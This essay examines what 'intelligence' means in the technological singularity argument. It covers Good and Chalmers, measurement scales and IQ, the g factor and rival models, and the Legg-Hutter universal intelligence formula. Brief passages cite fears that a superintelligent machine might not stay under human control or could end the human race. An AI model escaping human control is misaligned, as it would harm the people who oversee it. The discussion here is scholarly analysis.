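# Intelligence in the singularity debate: what the word means, whether it can be measured, and whether it can be raised

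## How the singularity argument uses the word intelligence

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technology changes so fast that it causes a break in human history. In mathematics, the word means a point at which a quantity grows without bound in finite time, and some versions of the idea also draw on that meaning. In the best-known version, intelligence is the cause. People build a machine more intelligent than themselves, that machine designs a more intelligent one, and the process repeats in an "intelligence explosion". For decades people discussed this mainly on internet forums and in popular books, but it is now a common topic in the AI industry. In July 2026 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, said that the singularity was under way, and in October Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund that it had begun that year.

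In *The Singularity Controversy*, Eden (2016) found the same three elements in every careful account of the singularity: acceleration, a discontinuity in history, and superintelligence, meaning an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Authors differ over what accelerates. Some track computation per dollar, which anyone can measure without a theory of the mind by counting operations and dollars. An argument that intelligence itself accelerates has to assume that a system can have more of it and that having more has particular effects.

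### Good's argument

The standard form of the argument comes from the statistician I. J. Good, whose *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. An intelligence explosion would follow, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first such machine would therefore be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it is docile enough to tell people how to control it. Later quotations often drop this proviso, but Vinge (1993) keeps it in *The Coming Technological Singularity*.

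Good defines his machine as one that surpasses everyone at every intellectual activity. It therefore ranks above people however their abilities are weighted, and nobody has to settle how much memory counts against imagination, or whether one number could express both. Because machine design is one of these activities, the machine's skill as a designer follows from the definition and needs no evidence. The definition does not guarantee the later machines, though, because a machine could design better than people do and still be unable to improve on itself.

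The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) argued in *The Singularity* that if people designed the first machine, it lies within the range of what people can design. If the machine is a better designer than people are, it can design machines beyond that range, including one more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor, and if every machine does what it is capable of, the result is a series of ever more intelligent machines. The argument assumes that a better designer can design more intelligent machines, rather than only designing the same machines faster.

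### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers also broke the argument into premises, so that an opponent has to say which one fails. "AI", in his usage, is artificial intelligence at least equal to an average human's. "AI+" exceeds the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument has three premises, each of which holds only if no "defeater" gets in the way:

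1. People will build AI within centuries.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow within decades.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow within decades of that.

The conclusion is that superintelligence will arrive within centuries, again barring defeaters. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest or a successful ban.

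Chalmers gave two arguments for the first premise. One is that the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have some foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. Chalmers judged intelligence by behaviour alone and set aside the objection that a machine might lack a real mind, because a system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it was conscious.

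The second premise depends on how people first create AI. Chalmers expected them to use an "extendible" method, one they can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Machine learning looks extendible because engineers can improve the algorithm or train for longer. Ordinary human reproduction doesn't seem extendible, and neither does brain emulation by itself, since beyond some point a more faithful copy of a brain is no more intelligent.

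The third premise is Good's argument again, and it contains what Chalmers considered the most crucial assumption, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. He called this the proportionality thesis. Without it, intelligence could rise with every generation and still never explode. If superintelligence takes 100 times human intelligence, Chalmers's illustrative figure, and each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the 49th generation gets there. But if the gain halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, even an endless series of generations never gets more than about 21% above its starting point.

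### What the argument asks of intelligence

Taken together, the two versions need intelligence to meet three demands:

- **Ranking.** People and machines can be placed in one order, from less intelligent to more.
- **Design.** More intelligence makes a better designer of intelligent systems.
- **Power.** More intelligence brings more power over the world.

The demand that intelligence bring power is not among Chalmers's premises, but it is why people care about the conclusion. Good opened his paper by saying that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Vinge thought such a machine would be no more humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. Chalmers listed a cure for all known diseases among the possible benefits and the end of the human race among the dangers. He also granted that none of these outcomes follows from the meaning of "intelligence". People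 care about particular capacities, such as doing science, making weapons or taking over the world, and whether intelligence correlates with each of them is a separate question. He expected intelligence to correlate more closely with calculation than with wisdom.

Critics can accept one part of the singularity argument and reject another. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) accepts for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent notion and that machines may approach the human level of it, but disputes that it would grow explosively. He cites others, including the philosopher Jesse Prinz, who doubt the notion itself. A critic could also accept that intelligence can be ranked and that it enables machines to design better successors, but doubt that it gives them power, since a machine that designs brilliant successors may have no factory, no money and nobody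 who follows its orders. Answering these objections requires different evidence. Proof that mental tests measure something real, for example, would answer Prinz's objection but not Thorstad's.

### Vinge's routes

None of the three demands mentions computers. Whatever raises intelligence far enough could start the process, and for that reason the enhancement of human beings has belonged to the debate since its early days. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, listed four ways in which science might produce greater-than-human intelligence:

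- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks that, together with their users, "wake up" as a superhuman entity;
- interfaces between people and computers so intimate that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent;
- biological improvement of the natural human intellect.

Every route except the first involves human beings. Vinge called the work on networks and interfaces Intelligence Amplification, and thought it was probably a much easier route than pure AI because the hardest development problems are already solved in humans. He said that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test that existed at the time. The tests cannot show whether that person has become more intelligent or has only acquired a good tool. Vinge predicted, mostly from trends in computer hardware, that greater-than-human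 intelligence would arrive between 2005 and 2030.

Chalmers also allowed that people might enhance brains through genes, drugs, surgery, education or implants, and that an enhanced person might find further enhancements that nobody today could find. He set the human baseline at current standards, so enhanced people can exceed it, and he counted a sufficiently intelligent person with computer parts as AI+. But he expected biology to limit the brain's speed and architecture, so enhancement would be at best the first stage of an explosion. Eden treats the machine route and the human route as two different singularities, with different hopes and dangers, and blames much of the debate's confusion on writers who mix them up.

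### Ranks, intervals and ratios

"Ten per cent more intelligent" makes sense only on a certain kind of scale. The usual classification of scales goes back to the psychologist S. S. Stevens, whose *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) sorted them by which changes to the numbers preserve what they represent.

An ordinal scale, such as the hardness scale for minerals, gives only order, so any other numbers in the same order would serve as well. An interval scale, such as Celsius, has equal steps but no true zero. Converting 20°C and 10°C to 68°F and 50°F shows that the first temperature is not twice as hot as the second. A ratio scale has equal steps and a true zero, so only the unit is a matter of choice. A plank twice as long as another in inches is also twice as long in centimetres. *Discourse on measurement* (Pedersen, Kellen and colleagues, 2025) uses these distinctions as a test,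 in which a statement about a quantity is meaningful if its truth does not depend on which of the permitted scales one picks. "Diamond is a hundred times harder than gold" fails because it may be true on one standard scale of hardness and is false on another.

IQ fails the same test, and its history explains why people expect it to pass. When the German psychologist William Stern proposed the intelligence quotient in 1912, it was a real quotient of two ages, mental age divided by actual age, which testers then multiplied by 100. An eight-year-old who could do what twelve-year-olds usually do scored 150. Modern test makers no longer divide one age by another. They give the test to a large sample of people of the same age, see where each raw score falls in that group, and place the result on a bell-shaped curve with the average set at 100. The spread of the curve is also a convention. The standard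 deviation is usually 15 points, but *Agreement between clinicians' and care givers' assessment of intelligence in Nigerian children* mentions tests that use 16 or 24.

On the usual IQ scale, with a standard deviation of 15, about one person in 2,300 scores 150 or higher. On a scale with a standard deviation of 24, a person who scored 150 would score 180. The person is the same, so neither "1.5 times the average" nor "1.8 times the average" can be a fact about anyone's mind. The neuroscientist Richard Haier writes in *Increased intelligence is a myth (so far)* (2014) that a score of 130 puts someone in the top 2% of the population but does not make that person 30% smarter than someone who scores 100. Haier knew of no ratio scale of intelligence.

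Researchers disagree about whether IQ is even an interval scale, but treating it as ordinal looks safer. Stevens described intelligence tests as ordinal scales that try to approximate interval ones, and Pedersen and colleagues call IQ at best ordinal. Haier uses the word "interval", yet also says that a rise from 100 to 103 is not the same as a rise from 133 to 136, though the two would have to be equal on an interval scale.

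This matters because Chalmers's terms require different kinds of scale. AI and AI+ require only a ranking. AI++ requires at least an interval scale, because its definition compares the gap between mouse and human with the gap between human and machine. The gains of 10% and the hundredfold total require a ratio scale. IQ provides at most a ranking, and hardly even that for a machine beyond every human, since there is no population in which to rank it. Eden therefore treats IQ as meaningless for minds that far above ours.

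Chalmers conceded that if his argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one. He therefore accepted only measures that fit well enough with intuitive judgements of intelligence. This restriction is of limited help, because people are intuitively very confident that humans are more intelligent than mice, but have no intuition about how many times more intelligent.

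Speed has a ratio scale, and Haier reports that the psychologist Arthur Jensen proposed replacing test scores with reaction times in milliseconds. But speed would be the wrong quantity for the singularity argument. Chalmers assumes that running a mind faster does not make it more intelligent. Vinge made the same distinction when he asked whether a dog's mind, running at very high speed, would reach any human insight after a thousand years of living as a dog.

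### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth

The growth claims in the debate come in different strengths. Linear growth adds the same amount in each period. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor in each period. In hyperbolic growth the doublings themselves come faster and faster, until the quantity becomes infinite at a finite date. Here is what happens to a quantity that starts at 1 and reaches 2 after two years:

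| Years | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: adds 1 every two years | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.75 | 3 | 11 |
| Exponential: doubles every two years | 1 | 2 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 4 | 1,024 |
| Hyperbolic: each doubling takes half as long as the last | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | infinite | – |

The hyperbolic row follows the formula 4/(4 − *t*), where *t* is the time in years. It matches an early argument about computer speed by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, which Chalmers quotes. In the argument, speed doubles after every two years of designers' work, and the designers are machines running on the new hardware. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and the infinite series of doublings takes four years in total. If each new machine is also 10% more intelligent than its maker, intelligence passes every finite level by the same date. Chalmers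 added that physics would stop this well short of infinity.

Thorstad stresses that hyperbolic growth is a strong claim. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. Thorstad compares this with a well-known 1960 model that extrapolated the hyperbolic growth of world population to an infinite number of people by 2026.

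The kind of growth also depends on the kind of scale. Taking logarithms turns the exponential row into a straight line. Replacing each value *x* in the hyperbolic row with 1 − 1/*x*, which preserves the order of the values, also gives a straight line, rising from 0 to 1 in four years. On an ordinal scale, where only order matters, all three rows are equivalent, and "exponential growth in intelligence" means only that intelligence increases.

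### Five views of intelligence

How well the argument meets its three demands depends on what intelligence is, and views differ. Many psychologists hold that people have one general ability, which shows up in test results as a statistical factor called *g*. Some AI theorists define intelligence as success at reaching goals across many environments, a definition that covers both people and machines. Others deny that any single scale exists, because minds have many abilities and a system can be strong in one and weak in another. Still others attribute human power to culture and tools built up over generations, and expect much less from a cleverer individual brain. Chalmers argues that the argument for an intelligence explosion does not need the word, because it works with any capacity if having more of it makes a system at least proportionately better at creating systems that have it.

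## Intelligence as one general ability found by tests

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. A child with a large vocabulary is more likely than average to be good at arithmetic and seeing how shapes fit together. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold, and *g* is the factor that accounts for it. If *g* is also a real ability that people have in different amounts, as many psychologists believe, it is a candidate for what is supposed to grow in the singularity argument.

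### Spearman's schoolboys

The evidence goes back to 1904, when the English psychologist Charles Spearman compared boys' ranks in different subjects at a preparatory school in *General Intelligence*. He also tested how small a difference in pitch they could hear, and obtained a ranking of their musical ability. He then calculated the correlation between each pair of rankings. A correlation of 1 means two rankings agree perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

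| | Classics | French | English | Maths | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | – | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | 0.83 | – | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | – | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Maths | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | – | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | – | 0.40 |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 | – |

Every correlation is positive. Classics correlates most strongly with the other activities, and the values shrink almost without exception towards the right and bottom of the table. Music correlates more with classics than with pitch, which is odd if musical talent is mainly a good ear. Spearman proposed that all six activities draw on one "common fundamental Function", some more heavily than others, and that each also draws on something specific to itself. He added that the common function might be a group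 of functions, and said that the law needed far more evidence.

He was less careful when he concluded, from tests of 24 children at a village school in Berkshire, that general intelligence and the general ability to tell sensations apart coincide completely. After he corrected for measurement error, one of his estimates of the correlation between the two was 1.01, although a correlation cannot exceed 1.

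### A factor analysis by hand

Factor analysis is the method that turns a table like Spearman's into a claim about *g*. Suppose that three tests, A, B and C, correlate at 0.72 (A with B), 0.63 (A with C) and 0.56 (B with C). Spearman's model treats each score as a multiple of *g* plus a part that belongs to that test alone. The multiple is the test's "loading", and with scores in standard units it equals the test's correlation with *g*. If the separate parts are unrelated, two tests can correlate only through *g*, and their correlation is the product of their loadings:

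*a* × *b* = 0.72  
*a* × *c* = 0.63  
*b* × *c* = 0.56

Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third gives *a*² = 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 = 0.81. So *a* is 0.9, *b* is 0.8 and *c* is 0.7. The square of a loading is the share of a test's variance (the spread in people's scores) that goes with *g*. The shares are 81%, 64% and 49%, or about 65% on average. The rest is specific ability and measurement error.

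Three tests are too few to check the theory, because three equations with three unknowns usually have a solution. A fourth test adds predictions that could turn out to be wrong. If test D correlates at 0.54 with A, its loading must be 0.6, so it must correlate at 0.48 with B and 0.42 with C. If it doesn't, one factor can't explain all the correlations.

The scores of Spearman's boys come close to passing this kind of check. If one factor explains the correlations, then dividing a subject's correlation with classics by its correlation with English should give the same ratio for every other subject. The ratio is between 1.22 and 1.24 for French, pitch and music, but 1.09 for maths.

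Larger and more varied collections of tests did not fit Spearman's original theory, in which everything apart from *g* is specific to a single test. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007), recounts how researchers kept finding correlations left over after they had allowed for *g*. Two vocabulary tests, for example, have more in common than their loadings on *g* would predict. Hardly anyone now defends Spearman's original theory.

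### Carroll's hierarchy and the share that g explains

Psychologists responded by adding factors. The best-known result is American psychologist John B. Carroll's hierarchy, which has many narrow abilities at the bottom, a few broad ones such as memory and visual processing above them, and *g* at the top. *Introduction to the Special Section on Cognitive Abilities* (2004) reports wide consensus on this kind of arrangement.

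In the 1989 edition of the Woodcock-Johnson test, for example, correlations between the 29 subtests range from 0.046 to 0.728. Carroll fitted *g* and nine narrower factors to these correlations. According to *Is Psychometric g a Myth?*, a pseudonymous reply to Shalizi, *g* accounted for 59% of the variance that the ten factors explained together.

That 59% excludes variance specific to a single subtest, so it is not comparable with the 65% in the worked example. *g* usually explains a smaller share of the total variance in scores. Shalizi puts that share between a quarter and two-thirds, with a typical value of around a third. Warne and Burningham found a higher average in *Spearman's g found in 31 non-Western nations* (2019). Across 97 sets of test results from 52,340 people, the first factor explained an average of 45.9% of the variance, much as it does in Western samples. Only one factor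 emerged in 71 of the sets, and another 23 produced several correlated factors that reduced to one.

The positive manifold is therefore not limited to people with Western schooling. *A Demonstration of The Positive Manifold of Cognitive Test Inter-correlations* also reports it among 217 adults in Ecuador, where all 55 correlations between scores on 11 tests were positive. But finding a general factor in every dataset does not prove that it is the same factor each time, as the British magazine The Psychologist pointed out about Warne and Burningham's result.

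### What scores predict about schooling and work

People care about *g* mainly because it is related to performance outside the tests. *Fact and Fiction in Cognitive Ability Testing for Admissions and Hiring Decisions* reports that scores are consistently related to both academic and job performance. Some of the largest samples come from military training. Cucina and Hayes, in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring* (2023), cite a correlation of about 0.55 between ability and training results across ten US Navy schools with 26,097 trainees. Another review, covering 224,048 cases, found a corrected correlation of 0.44 between scores on the American military's entrance test and final grades in training.

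Estimates of the correlation between test scores and job performance have fallen a long way. From 1998 the standard estimate was 0.51, which depended heavily on a statistical correction. Employers tend to hire people of similar ability, so scores vary less among employees than among applicants, and this narrower range weakens the correlation. The old estimate assumed that the spread among employees was 67% of the spread in the wider group. With that assumption, the standard formula raises a correlation of 0.30 to about 0.42.

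In 2022 Sackett, Zhang and colleagues showed that researchers had been applying the correction to the wrong studies. They had calculated its size from studies that tested applicants and followed them into the job. But about 80% of the studies had tested existing employees, whom the employer had almost never chosen by that test. The range of their scores would usually be only a little narrower than that of applicants, so a large correction made the estimate too high. Without it the estimate fell to 0.31, and structured interviews replaced ability tests as the best single predictor. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023), a newer analysis from Sackett's group, used only studies from this century. Across 153 samples and 40,740 people, the correlation was 0.16 before correction and 0.22 after it. Squaring a correlation gives the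 share of the variation in performance that is associated with test scores, which is about 26% on the 1998 estimate and about 5% on the newest one.

Defenders of testing attribute the low correlations to how studies measure job performance. Most use supervisors' ratings, which may reflect things other than skill. Cucina and Hayes argue that the correlation is still near 0.51 when researchers measure the work itself. In a large US Army study, general ability correlated at only 0.15 with ratings by supervisors and peers, but at 0.65 with a measure of general soldiering proficiency. That measure included tests of job knowledge, which resemble ability tests, so some of the 0.65 may come from one kind of test predicting another. For purely hands-on tests in four branches of the US military, they report a correlation of 0.44 with the entrance test, which is twice Sackett's latest figure.

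Changes in the labour market may also have contributed to the fall. In *A longitudinal meta-analysis of range restriction estimates*, Steel and Fariborzi (2024) examined 649 correlations from four periods and found that both the raw and the corrected ones had dropped steeply. They think education is the reason, because employers increasingly ask for degrees and applicants are already much alike by the time they take an ability test. The dispute continues, and *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025) makes a new case for using the tests in hiring and admissions.

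*g* seems to be a better predictor of how well people learn and carry out tasks than of what their bosses think of them. But all these numbers are of limited use to the singularity argument, because they come from comparing people with other people, often ones with similar jobs and degrees. A correlation of 0.22 in such a group doesn't rule out a huge effect from a much larger difference in ability, but it isn't evidence for one either. The outcomes also don't include invention, which matters most to the argument.

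### How many causes can look like one

A general factor appears whenever all the correlations in a table are positive, whatever produced them. To show this, Shalizi generated random tables of positive correlations for five imaginary tests, with no causes behind them, and a single factor described 47% of the variance on average. With six tests it was 43%. He also ran a factor analysis on measurements of different car models and got a leading factor that goes up with price, weight, length and horsepower and down with fuel economy. This factor amounts to the car's size. It is a convenient summary, but nobody thinks that "bigness" causes a car to have a long wheelbase and a powerful engine.

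So *g* could also be a summary. At least three worked-out accounts explain how the positive manifold could arise without a single general ability.

The oldest of these explanations comes from the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson, who argued from 1914 that the mind has a very large number of independent elements, often called "bonds", and that any test draws on many of them. In his account, two tests correlate because they happen to draw on some of the same bonds. If all bonds matter equally, the correlation is the number of bonds the tests share divided by the square root of the product of the total number each test draws on.

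This can reproduce the worked example exactly. Suppose the mind has a pool of 10,000 unrelated bonds, and tests A, B and C use 8,100, 6,400 and 4,900 of them, all picked at random. A and B will share about 81% of B's bonds, or 5,184. Their correlation is this number divided by the square root of 8,100 × 6,400, which is 7,200, giving 0.72. The same calculation gives 0.63 for A and C, and 0.56 for B and C. Factor analysis would again report loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, but each loading would reflect only how much of the pool the test uses. It would also again report a *g* that explains 65% of the variance, although the mind in this example contains 10,000 separate abilities and no general one.

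Shalizi simulated a messier version with 11 tests, 1,000 imaginary people and 2,766 independent abilities. One factor described 48% of the variance, and the data passed a standard statistical test for having only one factor. When he repeated the simulation a thousand times with new random draws, one factor described 29% of the variance on average.

Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), proposed a different mechanism, which they call mutualism. Abilities start out unrelated and help each other grow. A child who reasons well works out the meanings of new words more quickly, and a child who knows more words can follow harder arguments. In a simple case with two abilities, each person has a natural limit for vocabulary, *K*₁, and another for reasoning, *K*₂, and the two limits are unrelated. If *m* is the strength of the help, growth stops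 when

vocabulary = *K*₁ + *m* × reasoning  
reasoning = *K*₂ + *m* × vocabulary

Solving the two equations gives a vocabulary of (*K*₁ + *mK*₂)/(1 − *m*²). The formula for reasoning is the same with the limits swapped. Both abilities depend on both limits, so they correlate even though nothing in the model corresponds to *g*. If the limits vary equally from person to person, the correlation is 2*m*/(1 + *m*²), which is 0.55 for *m* = 0.3.

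The psychologists Kristóf Kovács and Andrew Conway proposed process overlap theory in 2016, and it falls somewhere between Thomson's and Spearman's theories. It holds that a test item needs several mental processes at once. Some are specific, such as knowing words or rotating shapes. Others, such as keeping information in mind and ignoring distractions, are needed in nearly every kind of test. Strength in one process can't make up for failure in another. Someone who loses track of the question on half the items can get at most half right, however many words they know. The widely used processes therefore limit scores on all tests, which makes the scores rise and fall together. But there are several such processes, and *g* is an index of how well they work, much as a price index summarizes prices without causing them.

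These accounts have different consequences for raising intelligence. If *g* is one cause, improving it improves every mental ability. If Thomson's bonds are the explanation, there is no single cause to improve, and improving one bond out of 10,000 changes almost nothing. Under process overlap, it makes sense to improve the widely used processes first. Mutualism is the most encouraging account for small interventions, because gains in one ability spread to others. In the example above, raising the limit for vocabulary by 1 point raises vocabulary by 1.1 points and reasoning by 0.33.

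### What the defenders of g reply

Shalizi also argues that the positive correlations are partly a product of how psychologists build tests. A new test has to correlate with the old ones before anyone accepts it as an intelligence test, so the general factor is guaranteed. *Is Psychometric g a Myth?* gives a good answer. Several teams tried to build tests without a general factor and got one anyway, including the makers of the 1989 Woodcock-Johnson, who regarded *g* as a statistical artefact. Louis Thurstone claimed in 1938 to have measured seven independent abilities, but other psychologists soon showed from his own data that they were correlated. A set of 27 tasks based on the work of Jean Piaget, who had no interest in ranking children, also produced a strong general factor, and the children's results agreed closely with their scores on an ordinary IQ test. When twins raised apart and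 members of their families took 42 tests from three unrelated batteries, all 861 correlations between the tests were positive.

This rules out the idea that the positive manifold is an accident of test design. It does not show what causes the pattern, which Thomson, van der Maas, and Kovács and Conway all accept and try to explain.

In the same study of twins, the *g* from each of the three batteries was statistically indistinguishable from the *g* of the other two, although the batteries contained different tests. Shalizi's critic argues that if *g* were merely the sum of whatever abilities a battery uses, different batteries should yield different sums. That holds if each battery draws on a small part of the mind. But if each draws on most of the same large pool of abilities, as in Shalizi's simulation, the sums would be nearly identical. The result therefore rules out some versions of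 Thomson's theory but not others.

Defenders also point to evidence from outside the tests, including links between *g* and reaction times, brain measurements and genes. Shalizi notes that if each of Thomson's abilities is partly heritable, their sum is heritable too, so a heritable *g* fits either theory. He concedes that Thomson's model is not a realistic picture of thought. A single factor fits the scores it produces too well, while real intelligence tests always need more than one. He concludes only that factor analysis gives no evidence for a single general ability. One could still exist, but he thinks that what is known about the brain makes it unlikely.

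Another reply is that *g* may have many causes without being a myth. Stucchio, in *p, a statistical myth*, applies Shalizi's reasoning to the pressure of a gas. The forces on pistons of different sizes attached to a steel tank rise and fall together, so a factor analysis will find one general factor. The pressure comes from vast numbers of molecules, yet engineers rely on it every day. The comparison is a good argument against calling *g* a myth, but it is weaker support for one general ability that somebody could raise. Heating the tank raises the pressure on all the pistons, and nobody knows whether anything could raise all of a person's mental abilities in a similar way.

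### From people to animals and machines

Even if human *g* is real, it describes only how people differ from one another, so a trait that everyone has to the same degree contributes nothing to it. If some feature of the brain lets all healthy people, but no chimpanzees, learn languages, factor analysis of human test scores cannot detect it.

Singularity writers therefore often compare species instead. Bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct. People have no instinct for building either, but they can learn to build both, as well as bridges and space probes. Chimpanzees can't, although the human brain is only about three times as large as theirs. Something about human brains seems to help with an enormous range of tasks, and these writers call it general intelligence. On this view, asking about *g* is like trying to learn how birds fly by studying why some pigeons are faster than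 others. However, a modern engineer differs from a chimpanzee in education and inherited technology as well as in brain, and the comparison alone cannot separate the effects of these differences.

Research on animals gives the idea some support. Studies have found general factors within several species. In 2003 Louis Matzel and colleagues gave 56 mice five different learning tasks and found that one factor explained 38% of the variance in their performance. In 2011 Simon Reader and colleagues counted reports of tool use, innovation, social learning, deception and difficult foraging in 62 primate species, and found that species with more reports of one behavior tended to have more of the others. The mouse study compared individuals within a species, while the primate study compared species, and neither finding implies the other.

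The blogger Scott Alexander, in *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023), argues that the singularity debate needs only a loose concept of intelligence, not proof that *g* is one thing. He compares intelligence with strength. "Mike Tyson is stronger than my grandmother" is plainly true, and is shorthand for many claims about lifting, boxing and gripping that nearly always go together. Strength is still a useful concept even though there may be no answer to whether Tyson is stronger than Arnold Schwarzenegger, since one might win at boxing and the other at lifting weights. Alexander reports that scores on the verbal and mathematical parts of the SAT, the American college entrance test, correlate at 0.72, close to the 0.76 correlation between the strength of a person's two hands. So if strength exists, intelligence exists in the same loose way, and Einstein can be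 called more intelligent than a toddler even if nobody can say whether he was more intelligent than Beethoven.

Alexander extends this to animals and machines. Animals with more neurons tend to be better at a wide range of tasks, apart from special instincts such as bird navigation. Language models improved in a similar way. OpenAI's GPT-4 did better than GPT-2 on both halves of the SAT, mostly because it was trained with more computing power and data, not because of separate work on words and numbers. An intelligence explosion could then happen by ordinary means. An AI that is better than people at designing chips could help build a bigger AI, just as a person strong enough to open a tightly closed box of steroids could use them to become stronger still.

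Alexander claims only that this makes an explosion coherent, not that one will happen, and that claim seems right. His account provides the required ranking in clear cases, but it offers no ratio scale. The steroid box also explains only one step. For an explosion, the stronger person must find another box that they are now just strong enough to open, and then another.

Other participants in the debate objected to extending the idea of one general ability to machines. People's abilities may go together because people are all built in nearly the same way. Almost everyone has working eyes, a long-term memory and a language, so what varies is mostly how well the whole system works. AI systems can be built in entirely different ways. In 2023, GPT-4 would have done very well in a written exam on football but could not have kicked a ball, while a trained monkey might have been able to kick one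 without being able to pass the exam. Whether GPT-3 or a self-driving car is more intelligent may be an even worse question than the one about Tyson and Schwarzenegger.

Defenders of Alexander's view answered that computing power might make different abilities rise and fall together in machines, as shared biology does in people. If one large model handles text, images and the control of a robot, then more computation and data could improve all three. Researchers have begun to test this prediction by looking for a general factor in the benchmark scores of AI models.

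## Intelligence as success at goals across many environments

Calculating *g* requires a population that has taken the same tests, so it is of little use for judging one unusual machine. Many AI theorists instead define intelligence by results. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter looked for common features in definitions by psychologists and AI researchers, and proposed that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that receives information and acts, such as a person, a dog or a program.

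The definition does not specify what produces the success. Reasoning, planning and learning matter only because they help, and an alien mind could succeed by other means. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a convincing conversation by looking up every reply in an impossibly large table, yet seems to have no intelligence at all. Legg and Hutter reply that if a machine succeeds in enough environments, they do not care how it works.

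### Legg and Hutter's formula

In their model, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. In one example the environment tosses two coins, the agent guesses how many will land heads, and a correct guess earns $1. Always guessing "one" is best if the coins are fair, but a good agent will notice biased coins and change its guess. The rewards define the goal, so almost any game, test or job fits the model.

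An agent's universal intelligence is its expected reward in every environment, added up with simpler environments counting for more:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), summed over all environments μ

- π (pi) is the agent, a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ (mu) is an environment. The sum includes every environment that a computer program could simulate, provided its total reward never exceeds 1.
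- V(μ, π) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit halves it, so ten extra bits make an environment count for 1,024 times less.
- Υ (upsilon) is the result, the agent's universal intelligence.

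There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. For example, if a test question is "What follows 2, 4, 6, 8?", the expected answer is 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

The formula ranks simple agents sensibly. An agent that acts at random scores low. One that records which action brought the most reward after each observation does better, because nearly every environment has some regularity of this kind. A longer memory helps further, for example where the reward goes to an agent that keeps alternating "up" and "down". Planning also helps when the reward is delayed, as on a playground slide where climbing brings nothing but the ride down brings 16 times as much reward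 as resting at the bottom. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, ranks below the simple record-keeper because it can only play chess. AIXI scores highest. It is a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment consistent with its experience, gives the simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

### Why the choice of reference machine matters

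The length of a program depends on the computer that runs it, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. Suppose there are only three environments, and their shortest programs on one machine are 1, 2 and 3 bits long. Their weights are then 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. If their shortest programs on another machine are 1, 3 and 4 bits long, the weights become 1/2, 1/8 and 1/16.

| | Reward in environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 | Score on the first machine | Score on the second machine |
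|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.525 | 0.4875 |
| Agent B | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.55 | 0.40 |

B's score on the first machine, for example, is 0.5/2 + 0.8/4 + 0.8/8 = 0.55. B leads on that machine and A on the other, although neither agent has changed.

A well-known theorem limits the effect of choosing a different machine, but only loosely. Any of these machines can run another's programs with a translator, so program lengths differ by at most the length of the translator. In the example, a difference of one bit is enough to reverse the ranking. A translator of 100 bits could change a weight by a factor of 2^100. Legg and Hutter expected the choice between simple reference machines to make little difference to highly intelligent agents. But in a shorter early version, *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (2006), they conceded that it could matter for agents less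 complex than the reference machine.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how bad the choice of machine can be. They constructed machines that give a very large weight to one environment, which behaves normally as long as the agent follows a particular rule but gives no reward ever again once the agent breaks it. The rule can be almost anything, even "do nothing", and an agent that follows it scores almost as high as any agent can. An AIXI built on such a machine also follows the rule, and can score close to the minimum when measured on an ordinary machine. The constructed machine can be only slightly different from an ordinary one. Making AIXI follow the rule whenever it expects more than a thousandth of the maximum reward adds at most ten bits to the length of ordinary programs.

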